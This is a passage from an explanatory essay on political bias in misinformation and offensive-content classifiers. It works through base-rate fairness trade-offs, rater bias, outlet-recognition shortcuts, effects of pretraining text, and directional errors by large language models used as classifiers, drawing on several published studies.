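Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for calibration on each side, the same average score for reliable articles on both sides, and the same average score for unreliable ones. (Their own examples are about defendants, patients and people who see advertisements.) Call the average for reliable articles *x* and the average for unreliable ones *y*. If the scores are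 calibrated, a side's average score must equal its base rate:

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, so *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

At a base rate of 10%, *x* must be 0.11 times (1 − *y*). At 30%, it must be 0.43 times (1 − *y*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the classifier must give every unreliable article a score of 1 and every reliable one a score of 0. A classifier can therefore meet all three conditions only if it makes no mistakes or the two sides have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a classifier can come close to meeting all three only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and that the conflict applies to human judges as much as to software.

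Different base rates don't justify every gap between the two sides. With base rates of 10% on the left and 30% on the right, equal precision and equal miss rates produce a false positive rate 3.9 times as high on the right. The difference in base rates wouldn't fully explain the gap if the ratio were 8, or if flags on the right were also less precise. Applying this check to the disparity that Verhoeven and colleagues found on *misinfo-general* would require the precision and miss rate for each side.

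### Who measured the base rates?

The defence based on base rates assumes that the labels are right. Suppose that 10% of articles on both sides are truly unreliable, but the raters are harsher on the right and also mark 200 of its 900 reliable articles as unreliable. The right's measured base rate is now 30%. A classifier that matches these labels with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 will flag 300 right-leaning articles. If it catches the mislabelled articles as often as the truly unreliable ones, only 80 of the 300 are truly unreliable, and the other 220 are 24% of the right's 900 reliable articles. A tester who trusted the labels would measure a false-positive rate of only 8.6% and would conclude from the formula that even this rate was unavoidable.

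The COMPAS data have the same problem. Chouldechova points out that they include only offenders whom the authorities identified, and American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates will differ more than the true ones.

One answer is to use raters who don't share the suspected bias. Mosleh and colleagues had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same 60 news sites, and by those ratings the Trump group had still shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The American magazine Reason, which raised the question of who defines misinformation, describes a stricter test that used only Republicans' ratings. The pattern held there too, which is hard to explain by liberal bias among the raters. Earlier, *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites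 on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) found that people who followed politicians and other public figures with worse fact-checking records shared lower-quality news, whether fact-checkers or politically balanced groups rated the quality.

Politically balanced groups of raters can still make mistakes that both parties share. For example, people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it, and if one side reads more obscure sites, its news will get lower ratings. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so they are weak evidence of how many false articles each side shared.

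*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoided both problems by using Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to individual posts. X rates a note "helpful" only if users who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The study covered 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted notes. They wrote 70% of the posts whose notes were rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Their share of the posts with helpful notes ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

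Republicans' posts received more notes than Democrats' posts, and the imbalance was larger among helpful notes, because 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts became helpful, compared with 6.8% on Democrats' posts. If the imbalance came from Democrats writing most of the notes and targeting Republicans, it should have been smaller among helpful notes, since partisan notes would probably have trouble winning approval from both sides. Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans had posted more, but Democrats had written the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts.

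But that sample counts every post once, and a post that millions of people see is much more likely to attract a note than one that ten people see. If Republicans' posts reached more people, they could collect more notes without being false more often. Mosleh and Rand also worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a newer project by the same team, covers 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI systems Grok and Perplexity. These systems could serve as another set of raters, but they may have political leanings too.

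The evidence for a real difference between the two sides in what politically active Americans shared in these years is fairly strong, because the difference appears with several kinds of raters. This evidence doesn't provide base rates for the news articles a particular classifier will judge. A platform would need to measure those rates on its own articles, ideally with raters from both sides.

### Reliable articles with a flag

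A platform can defend flagging the right more often overall by showing that the right posts more unreliable material. This defence doesn't work for false positives, because the false positive rate is calculated only from reliable articles. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when truly negative cases in one group get higher scores, the people concerned "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

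The same classifier can seem fair to readers and unfair to publishers. In the table above, a reader can trust 80% of flags on either side, but a careful right-leaning publisher is nearly four times as likely as a careful left-leaning one to have a reliable article flagged. Chouldechova measures this harm by multiplying the penalty for a flag by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag loses an article 1,000 readers, the average reliable article loses 86 readers on the right and 22 on the left.

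The platform could argue that reliable right-leaning articles are harder to classify because they share subjects and phrases with unreliable ones. That may explain the gap, but the classifier would still penalise careful publishers for what others wrote. The explanation also needs testing. Chouldechova found that the gap in COMPAS's false positives between black and white defendants persisted among those with few or no earlier offences, so it did not come only from defendants with long criminal records. After she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants, down from 2.6 times. A tester could similarly compare reliable left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same subject and in a similar tone.

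A better defence is that closing the gap would let through too many unreliable articles. In the worked example, lowering the right's false positive rate to 2.2% at the same precision would avoid flagging 44 reliable articles but miss another 178 unreliable ones. The number missed would probably be smaller in practice, since raising the threshold usually makes the remaining flags more precise. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. A wrong flag does little damage if it sends the article to a human reviewer who can clear it within the hour, but if it hides the article automatically, the publisher may lose most of its readers for that story before anyone notices the mistake.

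## Why does training produce political bias?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels, using any feature of the text that helps. Some of these features are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but aren't what the classifier is meant to judge. An outlet's house style is a shortcut for predicting the political leaning of its articles, and relying on it produces source dependence. Political vocabulary can be a shortcut for predicting reliability if most of the unreliable training articles come from one side, and relying on it produces directional bias. Uneven data, slanted labels and a language model's pretraining text can also tilt the errors towards one side.

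### Recognising the outlet

Classifiers like BERT are usually trained to reduce cross-entropy loss. For each article the loss is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. In the dataset that Baly and colleagues collected, 34.6% of the articles are left, 28.1% centre and 37.3% right. A classifier that used those proportions as its probabilities for every article would have an average loss of 1.09. If it instead recognised each outlet and gave the outlet's usual label a probability of 0.97 and the other two 0.015 each, its average loss would fall to −0.97 × ln(0.97) − 0.03 × ln(0.015) = 0.16, because about 97% of the articles carry their outlet's usual label. This would reduce the loss by 86% without using any political content.

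Once the classifier has recognised the outlet, further training also teaches it little else. With the softmax function, each training step pushes up the raw score of the correct category in proportion to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier assigns to that category. For a right-wing article, that push is 0.63 when *q* is 0.373 but only 0.03 once the classifier has recognised the outlet. The push to learn from the article's arguments is then about a twentieth as strong.

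This only happens if outlets are easy to recognise. Baly and colleagues tested this by training BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published each article. It was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always naming the largest outlet. Its macro F1 was lower, at 59.72 out of 100, so it did worse on many of the smaller outlets. The researchers had already deleted the names of outlets and authors, so BERT must have relied mostly on subtler signs.

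That is enough to account for BERT's whole score on the random split. A program could name the outlet and then look up its leaning. If it got the leaning right 97% of the time when it named the correct outlet, and a third of the time when it didn't, it would be about 84% accurate, compared with BERT's 79.83%. The two tests used different articles, so the comparison is loose, and it shows only that recognizing outlets could produce BERT's score. The better evidence that BERT relied on recognizing outlets is its sharp drop in accuracy on unseen ones.

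Propaganda detectors have the same problem. In *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) built a model that scores how propagandistic an article is, and tested it on sources absent from training to penalise algorithms that had learned the sources instead of the task. They tried features such as writing style, readability and certain keywords, all of which can differ between two newspapers for reasons unrelated to propaganda. According to a survey of datasets by Verhoeven and colleagues, their dataset has about 51,000 articles from 104 sources, but only 10 of the sources are propagandistic, so a model can do well by learning to recognise those 10. More powerful models are better at recognising sources, which would explain why they lost more accuracy on new ones.

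Other datasets contain different shortcuts. In one from the same survey, paid volunteers turned true articles into false ones with small edits, so a classifier can look for the editors' style. In another, about COVID-19, the true articles came from nine reliable publishers and the false ones from fact-checking sites. *Detection of abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that published scores on popular datasets of abusive posts were much higher than in more realistic tests, especially when researchers had searched for abusive posts instead of sampling at random. If a few prolific users wrote most of the abuse in a dataset, a classifier can learn to recognise those users, much as BERT recognised outlets.

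Results from the 2019 competition on hyperpartisan news, SemEval-2019, also fit this explanation. The best systems did better when trained only on articles labelled by hand, without those labelled by outlet. Recognising a website helps less when people label each article separately. But the organisers also took the test articles from the hand-labelled set. Training data that resemble the test data usually help, so training only on hand-labelled articles might have given better results even if no system had learned to recognise outlets.

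### When outlets are hard to recognise

Verhoeven and colleagues tested publisher identification on *misinfo-general* and got a very different result. They trained the same kind of classifier to predict each article's publisher instead of its reliability label. Its MCC was only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for reliability. Its average F1 was 0.14 with publishers weighted by size and 0.04 with all publishers weighted equally. They conclude that the classifier could identify only the most prolific publishers, and that publisher identification can't entirely explain the reliability classifier's performance.

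Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. *misinfo-general* has between 92 and 438 publishers in each year, so the model usually has far more to choose from. It excludes articles in which more than 5% of the sentences also appeared elsewhere in the same publisher's output, which removes a lot of standard text. The experiment also froze most of the language model's weights, which limits how much house style the model can learn. Training every weight might make the publishers easier to identify.

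A low score on identifying publishers doesn't rule out that a classifier uses style, either. To rate reliability, it only has to separate two groups of publishers. It might detect that an article resembles those from small conspiracy websites without being able to identify which of fifty such websites published it.

In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they retrained the reliability classifier 15 times on articles from 2021 and left each publisher out of five of the runs. For most publishers, the classifier's confidence in the correct label barely changed when their articles were left out of training. The clear drops were mostly among large publishers that count as reliable, such as the BBC, CBS News and The Sun. The classifier therefore seems to rely on recognising a minority of big outlets in this collection and to judge the rest by features they share with others. In a dataset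 with a dozen outlets, nearly all of them are big enough for a classifier to recognise.

### Leaning as a proxy for reliability

Suppose that 60% of the right-leaning articles in a training set are labelled unreliable, compared with 20% of the left-leaning ones. This hypothetical example shows how a bias could arise, but it isn't evidence of what causes bias in any real classifier.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a classifier should assign if it uses the leaning of an article as well as other evidence. It is easiest to write with odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

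odds of unreliable = base odds for that leaning × P(evidence | unreliable) / P(evidence | reliable)

The base odds of being unreliable are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for right-leaning articles and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for left-leaning ones. Suppose two articles differ only in their leaning, and the only other evidence is neutral, such as an average length that is equally common in reliable and unreliable articles. The last fraction is then 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 and 0.25. The right-leaning article has a 60% chance of being unreliable and the left-leaning one 20%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold flags the first and passes the second.

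The same difference affects how the classifier treats evidence that isn't neutral. It flags a right-leaning article unless the evidence favours reliability clearly enough to bring the fraction below 0.67. It flags a left-leaning article only if the fraction is above 4, so the evidence against it must be six times as strong as for a right-leaning article.

Suppose that sensational headlines appear on 70% of unreliable articles and 20% of reliable ones, on both sides:

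| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of unreliable, sensational headline | 47% | 84% |
| Probability of unreliable, plain headline | 9% | 36% |
| Reliable articles flagged | 0% | 20% |
| Unreliable articles missed | 100% | 30% |

With equal numbers of articles from each side, this classifier is 77% accurate, but it catches no unreliable left-leaning articles. A classifier that flagged every sensational headline, regardless of leaning, would be 76% accurate. It would flag 20% of reliable articles and miss 30% of unreliable ones on both sides. Training favors the first classifier because it is one percentage point more accurate.

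Peters describes three ways a group can end up with worse labels in the training data, and each could produce the 60% and 20%. The raters might have been harsher on the right, the developer might have collected hoax sites from the right and respected newspapers from the left, or the difference might be real. The classifier learns the same rule in every case because the calculation uses only the labels.

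Deleting the outlet's leaning from the data wouldn't prevent political bias. Peters points out that a hiring program can infer a candidate's politics from a postcode, a degree subject or campaigning experience. An article contains at least as many clues. For example, American opponents of the estate tax often call it the "death tax", and a classifier can learn which term appears more often in articles marked unreliable without understanding either one.

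### Does the proxy explain the errors on *misinfo-general*?

If a reliability classifier treated right-wing leaning as a sign of unreliability, it would wrongly flag more reliable articles on the right but miss fewer unreliable ones. Classifiers trained on *misinfo-general* do wrongly flag more reliable articles on the right, as the earlier comparison by leaning showed, but Verhoeven and colleagues did not find that they were better at catching unreliable ones. For publishers that MBFC calls Questionable, the median predicted accuracy was 46% on the left and 31% on the right, even though the training data contained far more unreliable articles from the right.

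The proxy can't explain that result by itself. The classifier makes more mistakes of both kinds on right-leaning articles, so it seems to have more trouble telling reliable from unreliable ones there. This poorer separation could still be hiding a proxy effect. Researchers could check by changing only the words that signal an article's leaning, as has been done with politicians' names in sentiment tests.

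Tone may contribute to the errors on both the left and the right. Verhoeven and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o-mini to label the emotions in a sample of articles, and found that emotional language depended more on an outlet's partisanship than on its reliability. A classifier that treated anger as a sign of unreliability would wrongly flag reliable partisan articles from both sides and pass calm but unreliable ones from the centre. This fits their finding that centrist publishers receive the fewest wrong flags. But they doubt that emotion is a strong enough clue to be a shortcut on its own, and it wouldn't explain why the right does worse than the left.

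### Uneven amounts of data

Classifiers tend to do better on the outlets that supplied more of their training articles. In a statistical model that Verhoeven and colleagues fitted to their results, the odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times as high for each tenfold increase in an outlet's training articles. If an outlet with 100 training articles had an accuracy of 70%, a similar one with 1,000 would reach about 82%, and one with 10,000 about 89%. Going from 10 articles to 1,000 multiplies the odds by 1.91², or about 3.65. (The paper gives 3.82, which is 1.91 doubled instead of squared.)

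Outlet recognition may again explain part of this effect, since the classifier could identify only the most prolific publishers. The effect creates a directional bias if one side's outlets are mostly small. A dataset that takes its left-wing articles from three national newspapers and its right-wing articles from sixty blogs would probably produce more errors on right-wing articles, even with equal numbers of articles from each side.

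But a shortage of data doesn't explain why classifiers do worse on right-leaning outlets in *misinfo-general*. In every year from 2018 to 2022, the collection has more articles from reliable right-leaning outlets than from reliable left-leaning ones. In 2022, for example, 13.1% of all articles came from reliable outlets on the right and 9.9% from reliable outlets on the left. Even when the statistical model controls for each outlet's number of training articles, country, year and MBFC rating for factual reporting, the odds of a correct answer are about 22% lower for a reliable right-leaning outlet than for a reliable left-leaning one.

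### Examples from only one side

The choice of training examples matters as well as their number. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, started with German tweets that human annotators had labelled, 5,147 as offensive and 10,420 as inoffensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced the inoffensive ones, in stages, with tweets from a radical left-wing network, a radical right-wing network or Twitter in general. To find each network, they chose seven accounts, including politicians, youth organisations and extremist groups, and looked for users who had retweeted at least four of them. They also matched the topics of the new tweets to those of the old ones.

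When all the inoffensive tweets were replaced, the average F1 was 84.8% with neutral tweets, 83.1% with left-wing tweets and 78.7% with right-wing tweets. The right-wing version differed from the other two once a third of the inoffensive tweets were replaced, while the left-wing version fell behind the neutral one only when all of them were.

Two tweets suggest how this works. One, which annotators had labelled offensive, mocked *Gutmenschen*, or do-gooders, a word that the German right uses against its opponents. The neutral and left-wing classifiers gave the tweet probabilities of 0.53 and 0.54 of being offensive, but the right-wing classifier gave it 0.09. The word appeared more often among the supposedly inoffensive right-wing tweets, so it was a weaker sign of offence for that classifier. The other tweet said that Angela Merkel would have been history long ago if the people could elect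 the chancellor directly. Annotators had labelled it inoffensive, but the left-wing classifier gave it a probability of 0.96. In that classifier's training data, the German word for chancellor appeared only in offensive tweets.

These examples are more convincing than the F1 scores. Wich and colleagues tested each classifier on held-back tweets from its own dataset, so the three classifiers had to distinguish the same offensive tweets from different inoffensive ones. If most of the offensive tweets were right-wing, the right-wing classifier had the hardest test. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say they can't confirm that right-wing data do more harm. Nobody had checked the new tweets for hate speech. The researchers assumed that the tweets were acceptable within their own networks because they were still online, which is doubtful for extremist groups. Some of the right-wing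 classifier's apparent mistakes may therefore have come from training on hateful tweets labelled inoffensive.

### Who decides what is offensive

When people label posts one by one, their own politics can affect the labels. Peters cites an experiment by Iyengar and Westwood in which Americans chose between two students for a scholarship. Most picked the student who shared their politics, even when the other had better grades.

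For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their politics and their beliefs about race, free speech and other subjects.

More conservative participants tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.37) and less racist (r = −0.44), so politics accounts for about 14% and 19% of the variation between people in these ratings. The correlations with a scale of racist beliefs were stronger, at −0.51 and −0.57. But more conservative participants tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic.

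In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the effects were smaller, and Sap and colleagues don't report an association with political leaning for these posts. The 15 posts in the first study may have been unusually divisive, or politics may matter mainly because it goes along with beliefs about race, which the researchers measured separately.

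Differences between groups of annotators can grow when a developer combines their ratings into a single label. Suppose 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would call a certain post offensive, and the label is the majority view of three people. Three liberals would label it offensive 89.6% of the time, and three conservatives 35.2% of the time. The gap between the groups widens from 40 points to about 54, and the finished dataset doesn't record the disagreement.

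Sap and colleagues also tested PerspectiveAPI, a popular system for scoring toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. This doesn't prove that the system's own annotators held such beliefs, because a system that misses subtle racism by relying on obvious insults would give similar scores. For example, one of the anti-Black posts in the first study reads like an ordinary question about why there is no white history month and contains no insult.

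Slanted labels like these cause directional bias when the affected posts come mainly from one political side. They don't cause source dependence, because a classifier can reproduce its annotators' views equally well on authors who appear in its training data and authors who don't.

### What the language model learned earlier

Even with perfectly balanced labels, a classifier might inherit bias from the general text that BERT and similar models are first trained on. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this on RoBERTa. They trained four versions of the model further, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out text that seemed hateful. They then trained each version on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, with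 the same settings. Any systematic difference between the versions should therefore come from the partisan text.

Overall results for hate speech hardly changed. On one of the two datasets, the balanced accuracy of the four versions ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%, and the original RoBERTa scored 88.7%. For misinformation, the original scored 88.8%, the left-leaning versions 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-leaning versions 86.5% and 86.0%.

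The differences are clearer in the results for hate speech against particular groups:

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.81 | 85.63 | 86.22 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 87.42 | 86.20 | 85.13 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.44 | 86.93 | 86.35 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.03 | 83.69 | 86.86 |

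Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against minority groups, and that right-leaning versions tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. These columns support the first conclusion well, although the gaps are only one or two points. They support the second less well, because the version trained on right-leaning news did best on hate against men, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit forums did worst.

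For misinformation, they report that left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and less sensitive to misinformation from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while right-leaning versions did the opposite. In one example, both left-leaning versions missed a false item about Bernie Sanders and the price of water in Flint, Michigan, which both right-leaning versions flagged. But the results for single outlets may rest on very few texts. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 82.35% on the Washington Times and 96.30% on National Review. If these are plain accuracies, they would fit 14 correct answers out of 17 and 26 out of 27, and one more mistake would lower the scores by about 6 and 4 points.

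The experiment is also another reason not to judge a classifier by a political questionnaire. Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit forums moved its score for social values on the Political Compass Test from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 to 10, but changed its balanced accuracy on the first hate speech dataset by less than a tenth of a point. Most of the other shifts on the questionnaire were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

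This controlled experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can affect which mistakes a classifier makes. However, it is dated, because developers now start from much larger models. Feng and colleagues also added partisan text on purpose, so their results don't show how much bias an ordinary mixture of text produces.

### How political is the training text?

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled the ordinary training data of three families of open language models. It used two other language models, one of which broke ties, to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. In Dolma 3, a large collection of web text, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77.

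The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 across the four pretraining collections. It was higher in the two sets used afterwards to turn a model into an assistant, at 6.28 for example conversations and 4.46 for data about which answers people prefer. But those two sets had a smaller share of political documents.

The classifier that produced these figures is itself biased, because it misses left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On news articles that people had labelled individually, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often labelled the rest neutral. On a smaller set of web documents, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. If missed documents were the only error and the rates for news applied to Dolma 3, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be 1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59,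 or about 2.3. The researchers therefore warn that they may have underestimated the share of left-leaning text.

Neutral documents wrongly labelled political could distort the ratio too, and they are harder to correct for. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14% of the neutral articles political. Its error rate must be lower on Dolma 3, where it labelled only 6% of all documents political. But neutral documents are so numerous there that even a 1% error rate would account for about a sixth of the political labels. A separate check without the classifier supports at least the direction of the imbalance. When the researchers counted news articles by the known leaning of their outlets, they again found more from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones in all three collections they could check this way.

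They also compared the training text's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' positions. The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation uses only eight points, and the four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore match a collection it had never trained on almost as well as its own, so the correlation is weak evidence of where its positions came from. The researchers state that their result doesn't establish a cause. Showing one would require changing the mixture and training the model again, as Feng and colleagues did on a small scale. The study also measured the models' positions from their responses to policy statements, so even a causal link wouldn't show that left-leaning training text makes a model wrongly flag more articles from the right.

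## Do large language models used as classifiers show the same bias?

Large language models used as classifiers can make the same kinds of mistakes as classifiers trained on labelled articles. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, found that three models from 2024 misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable left-leaning or centrist ones. Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar gap in a classifier they trained on reliability labels. When language models predict political leaning, the direction of their errors depends on the model and perhaps on the topic. Source dependence is harder to test in language models because their training text may already include an outlet's articles and descriptions of its reputation.

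Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates describe the tested versions, not language models in general.

### Classifying by prompt

Anyone with access to a language model can classify an article without collecting labelled examples. The user writes a prompt containing the article and the permitted answers, and the model generates its answer as the next words after the prompt. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked four models for the political leaning of news articles, with the instruction "Only respond with one of: left, center, or right."

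Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also look at the probability it assigns to each permitted answer. Suppose the next word is "left" with a probability of 0.30, "center" with 0.15 and "right" with 0.05, and the remaining 0.50 is spread over words that aren't permitted answers. Dividing the three probabilities by their total gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the label is "left". Debevc and colleagues scored their models this way.

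A media-based split is less informative for a prompted model, because there is no separate training set from which a tester could leave out an outlet. The model's pretraining text, much of it from the web, may include the outlet's other articles, its Wikipedia page, its rating from AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), and even the test article and its label. The articles in *misinfo-general* date from 2017 to 2022, and Verhoeven and colleagues warn that new language models have probably trained on some of the same text, and perhaps on fact checks of it. A high score on outlets that the tester never showed the model is therefore weak evidence that the model based its labels on the text of the articles.

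### Information about outlets

Verhoeven and colleagues compared their own classifier with two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used about 28,000 articles, two per publisher on each topic and at most 120 per publisher, and gave each model 512 tokens of each article.

| Model | F1, unreliable | F1, reliable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
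| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on *misinfo-general* | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Both reasoning models did better on unreliable articles but not on reliable ones. DeepSeek outperformed the trained classifier even though the random split gave the classifier an advantage, since its training data included other articles from the same publishers.

The models' written reasoning suggests one explanation, as it often referred to publishers and people quoted in the articles and to how reliable they were. The dataset masks a publisher's references to itself, but an article can still name the other outlets it relies on. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overestimate how well these models would do on truly unfamiliar material.

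That seems right, but the comparison can't show by how much, because the reasoning models are also far larger than the trained classifier and may be better at judging text. Also, not every reference to another outlet is a fault. A careful human reader also checks whom an article quotes, which is evidence about the article itself. Source dependence arises when the label comes from the reputation of the outlet that published the article.

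*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could judge a news outlet from its web domain alone, such as foxnews.com, by comparing its answers with MBFC's labels. Llama 3 70B gave the correct political leaning for 87.4% of outlets, compared with 42.7% from always picking the most common label. It did much worse on factual reporting, choosing correctly among low, mixed and high for 56.5% of outlets, slightly below the 57.1% from always answering "high".

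They then added articles to the prompt and kept the name. Llama's accuracy on leaning was 75.0%, while that of GPT-3.5 rose from 63.6% to 73.0%. The two tests probably used different outlets, so Llama's lower accuracy may not be due to the articles. The results with articles are all whole percentages and fit a sample of 100 outlets, whereas the results for names alone fit a sample of 429. The prompts also contained summaries instead of full articles, and the final answer was a majority vote over five summaries.

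Large language models contain the least information about obscure outlets. Mujahid and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on GPT-3.5's answers to detailed questions about each outlet, and the best one made more mistakes on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. Aggregators and platforms most need a classifier for obscure outlets, because well-known ones already have ratings.

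Mujahid and colleagues also cite Yang and Menczer (2025), who compared ChatGPT's credibility ratings of news outlets with those of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both ranked the outlets in the same order. Lin and colleagues found that expert ratings generally correlate highly with one another, so ChatGPT probably agreed with the experts less than another expert would have. The correlation doesn't show which outlets ChatGPT underrated, though. A model could rate every right-leaning outlet slightly too low and still put most outlets in nearly the right order.

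### Changing the name on the article

A more direct test of source dependence is to give a model the same article with no outlet named, then with the name of a left-leaning outlet, a right-leaning outlet and an invented one. Because the text stays the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from the name. Elbouanani and colleagues used the same idea when they swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences.

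Suppose a model flags 10 of 100 articles as unreliable when they carry no outlet name, 12 under an invented name, 11 under a left-leaning outlet's name and 22 under a right-leaning outlet's name. Naming an unfamiliar outlet adds 2 flags. Naming the right-leaning outlet adds 10 more, which must come from what the model associates with that outlet. This result would show source dependence, and it would also show directional bias if it held across many pairs of equally reliable outlets.

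A model may still recognize an article's outlet when the name is hidden. BERT could identify most articles' outlets after Baly and colleagues had deleted the names, and a larger model may also have been trained on the article itself. The safest test articles are ones published after the model's training data ends, preferably by outlets that didn't exist before then. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model can look up the outlet's rating.

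### Reliable outlets on the right

Loru and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B with NewsGuard, an American company whose staff rate the reliability of news sites. They began with 7,715 English-language sites, half of which NewsGuard rated reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their homepages. Each model received the homepage text and answered whether the outlet was reliable, which way it leaned politically and which keywords explained the rating. The prompt didn't define reliability.

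The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those as unreliable.

To compare political sides, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 sites, the size of the smallest group, from each combination of leaning and reliability. All three models called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable "substantially more often" than reliable sites on the left or in the centre. If the smallest group's error rate were 30%, its 95% margin of error would be about 14 points, and drawing from the same 40 sites 10,000 times doesn't reduce it. A large gap in all three models is unlikely to be pure chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

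The models' keywords suggest, but don't prove, that the models treated political content and leaning as signs of a site's reliability. For unreliable sites, the keywords taken from the homepage often included "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "fake news". Keywords associated with right-leaning sites appeared almost exclusively in descriptions of unreliable ones, while "local news" was common for reliable sites. However, the models generated these keywords as explanations, which may differ from what determined the ratings, and terms like "deep state" may in fact be more common on unreliable sites.

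The reliable right-leaning sites may also have been closer to NewsGuard's dividing line than the reliable left-leaning ones. In that case, an imprecise model would misclassify more of them even if it had no political bias. Comparing sites with the same NewsGuard score would help separate this effect from political bias.

A second comparison, with MBFC's credibility ratings for 977 of the sites, is similarly ambiguous. The models agreed with MBFC on more than 90% of the sites it rated high or low in credibility. GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. MBFC's points system can lower an accurate outlet from high to medium credibility for being partisan, so the models may have labeled accurate but partisan outlets unreliable. But the medium category also includes outlets with weaker factual records, and some of those may deserve the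 label.

### Leftward and rightward errors

Zhang and colleagues counted the direction of errors when models predict leaning. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini on news articles about five topics, and limited each answer to three tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. With *R* as the number of rightward errors and *L* as the number of leftward ones, their description of the measure amounts to

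asymmetry = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A value of +1 means that every error was rightward and −1 that every error was leftward. GPT-4o mini's +0.48 on elections means that 74% of its counted errors were rightward. An asterisk marks values that are statistically significant:

| Topic | Articles | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | +0.23* | +0.20* | +0.15* | +0.48* |
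| Race and racism | 421 | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 1,136 | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.12* | +0.23* |
| LGBT | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | +0.27* |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.20 |

On these figures, all four models moved articles about elections to the right, and three of them moved articles about race to the left. The results for abortion aren't significant, partly because there were few articles. A value of 0.20 only becomes significant with about 100 errors.

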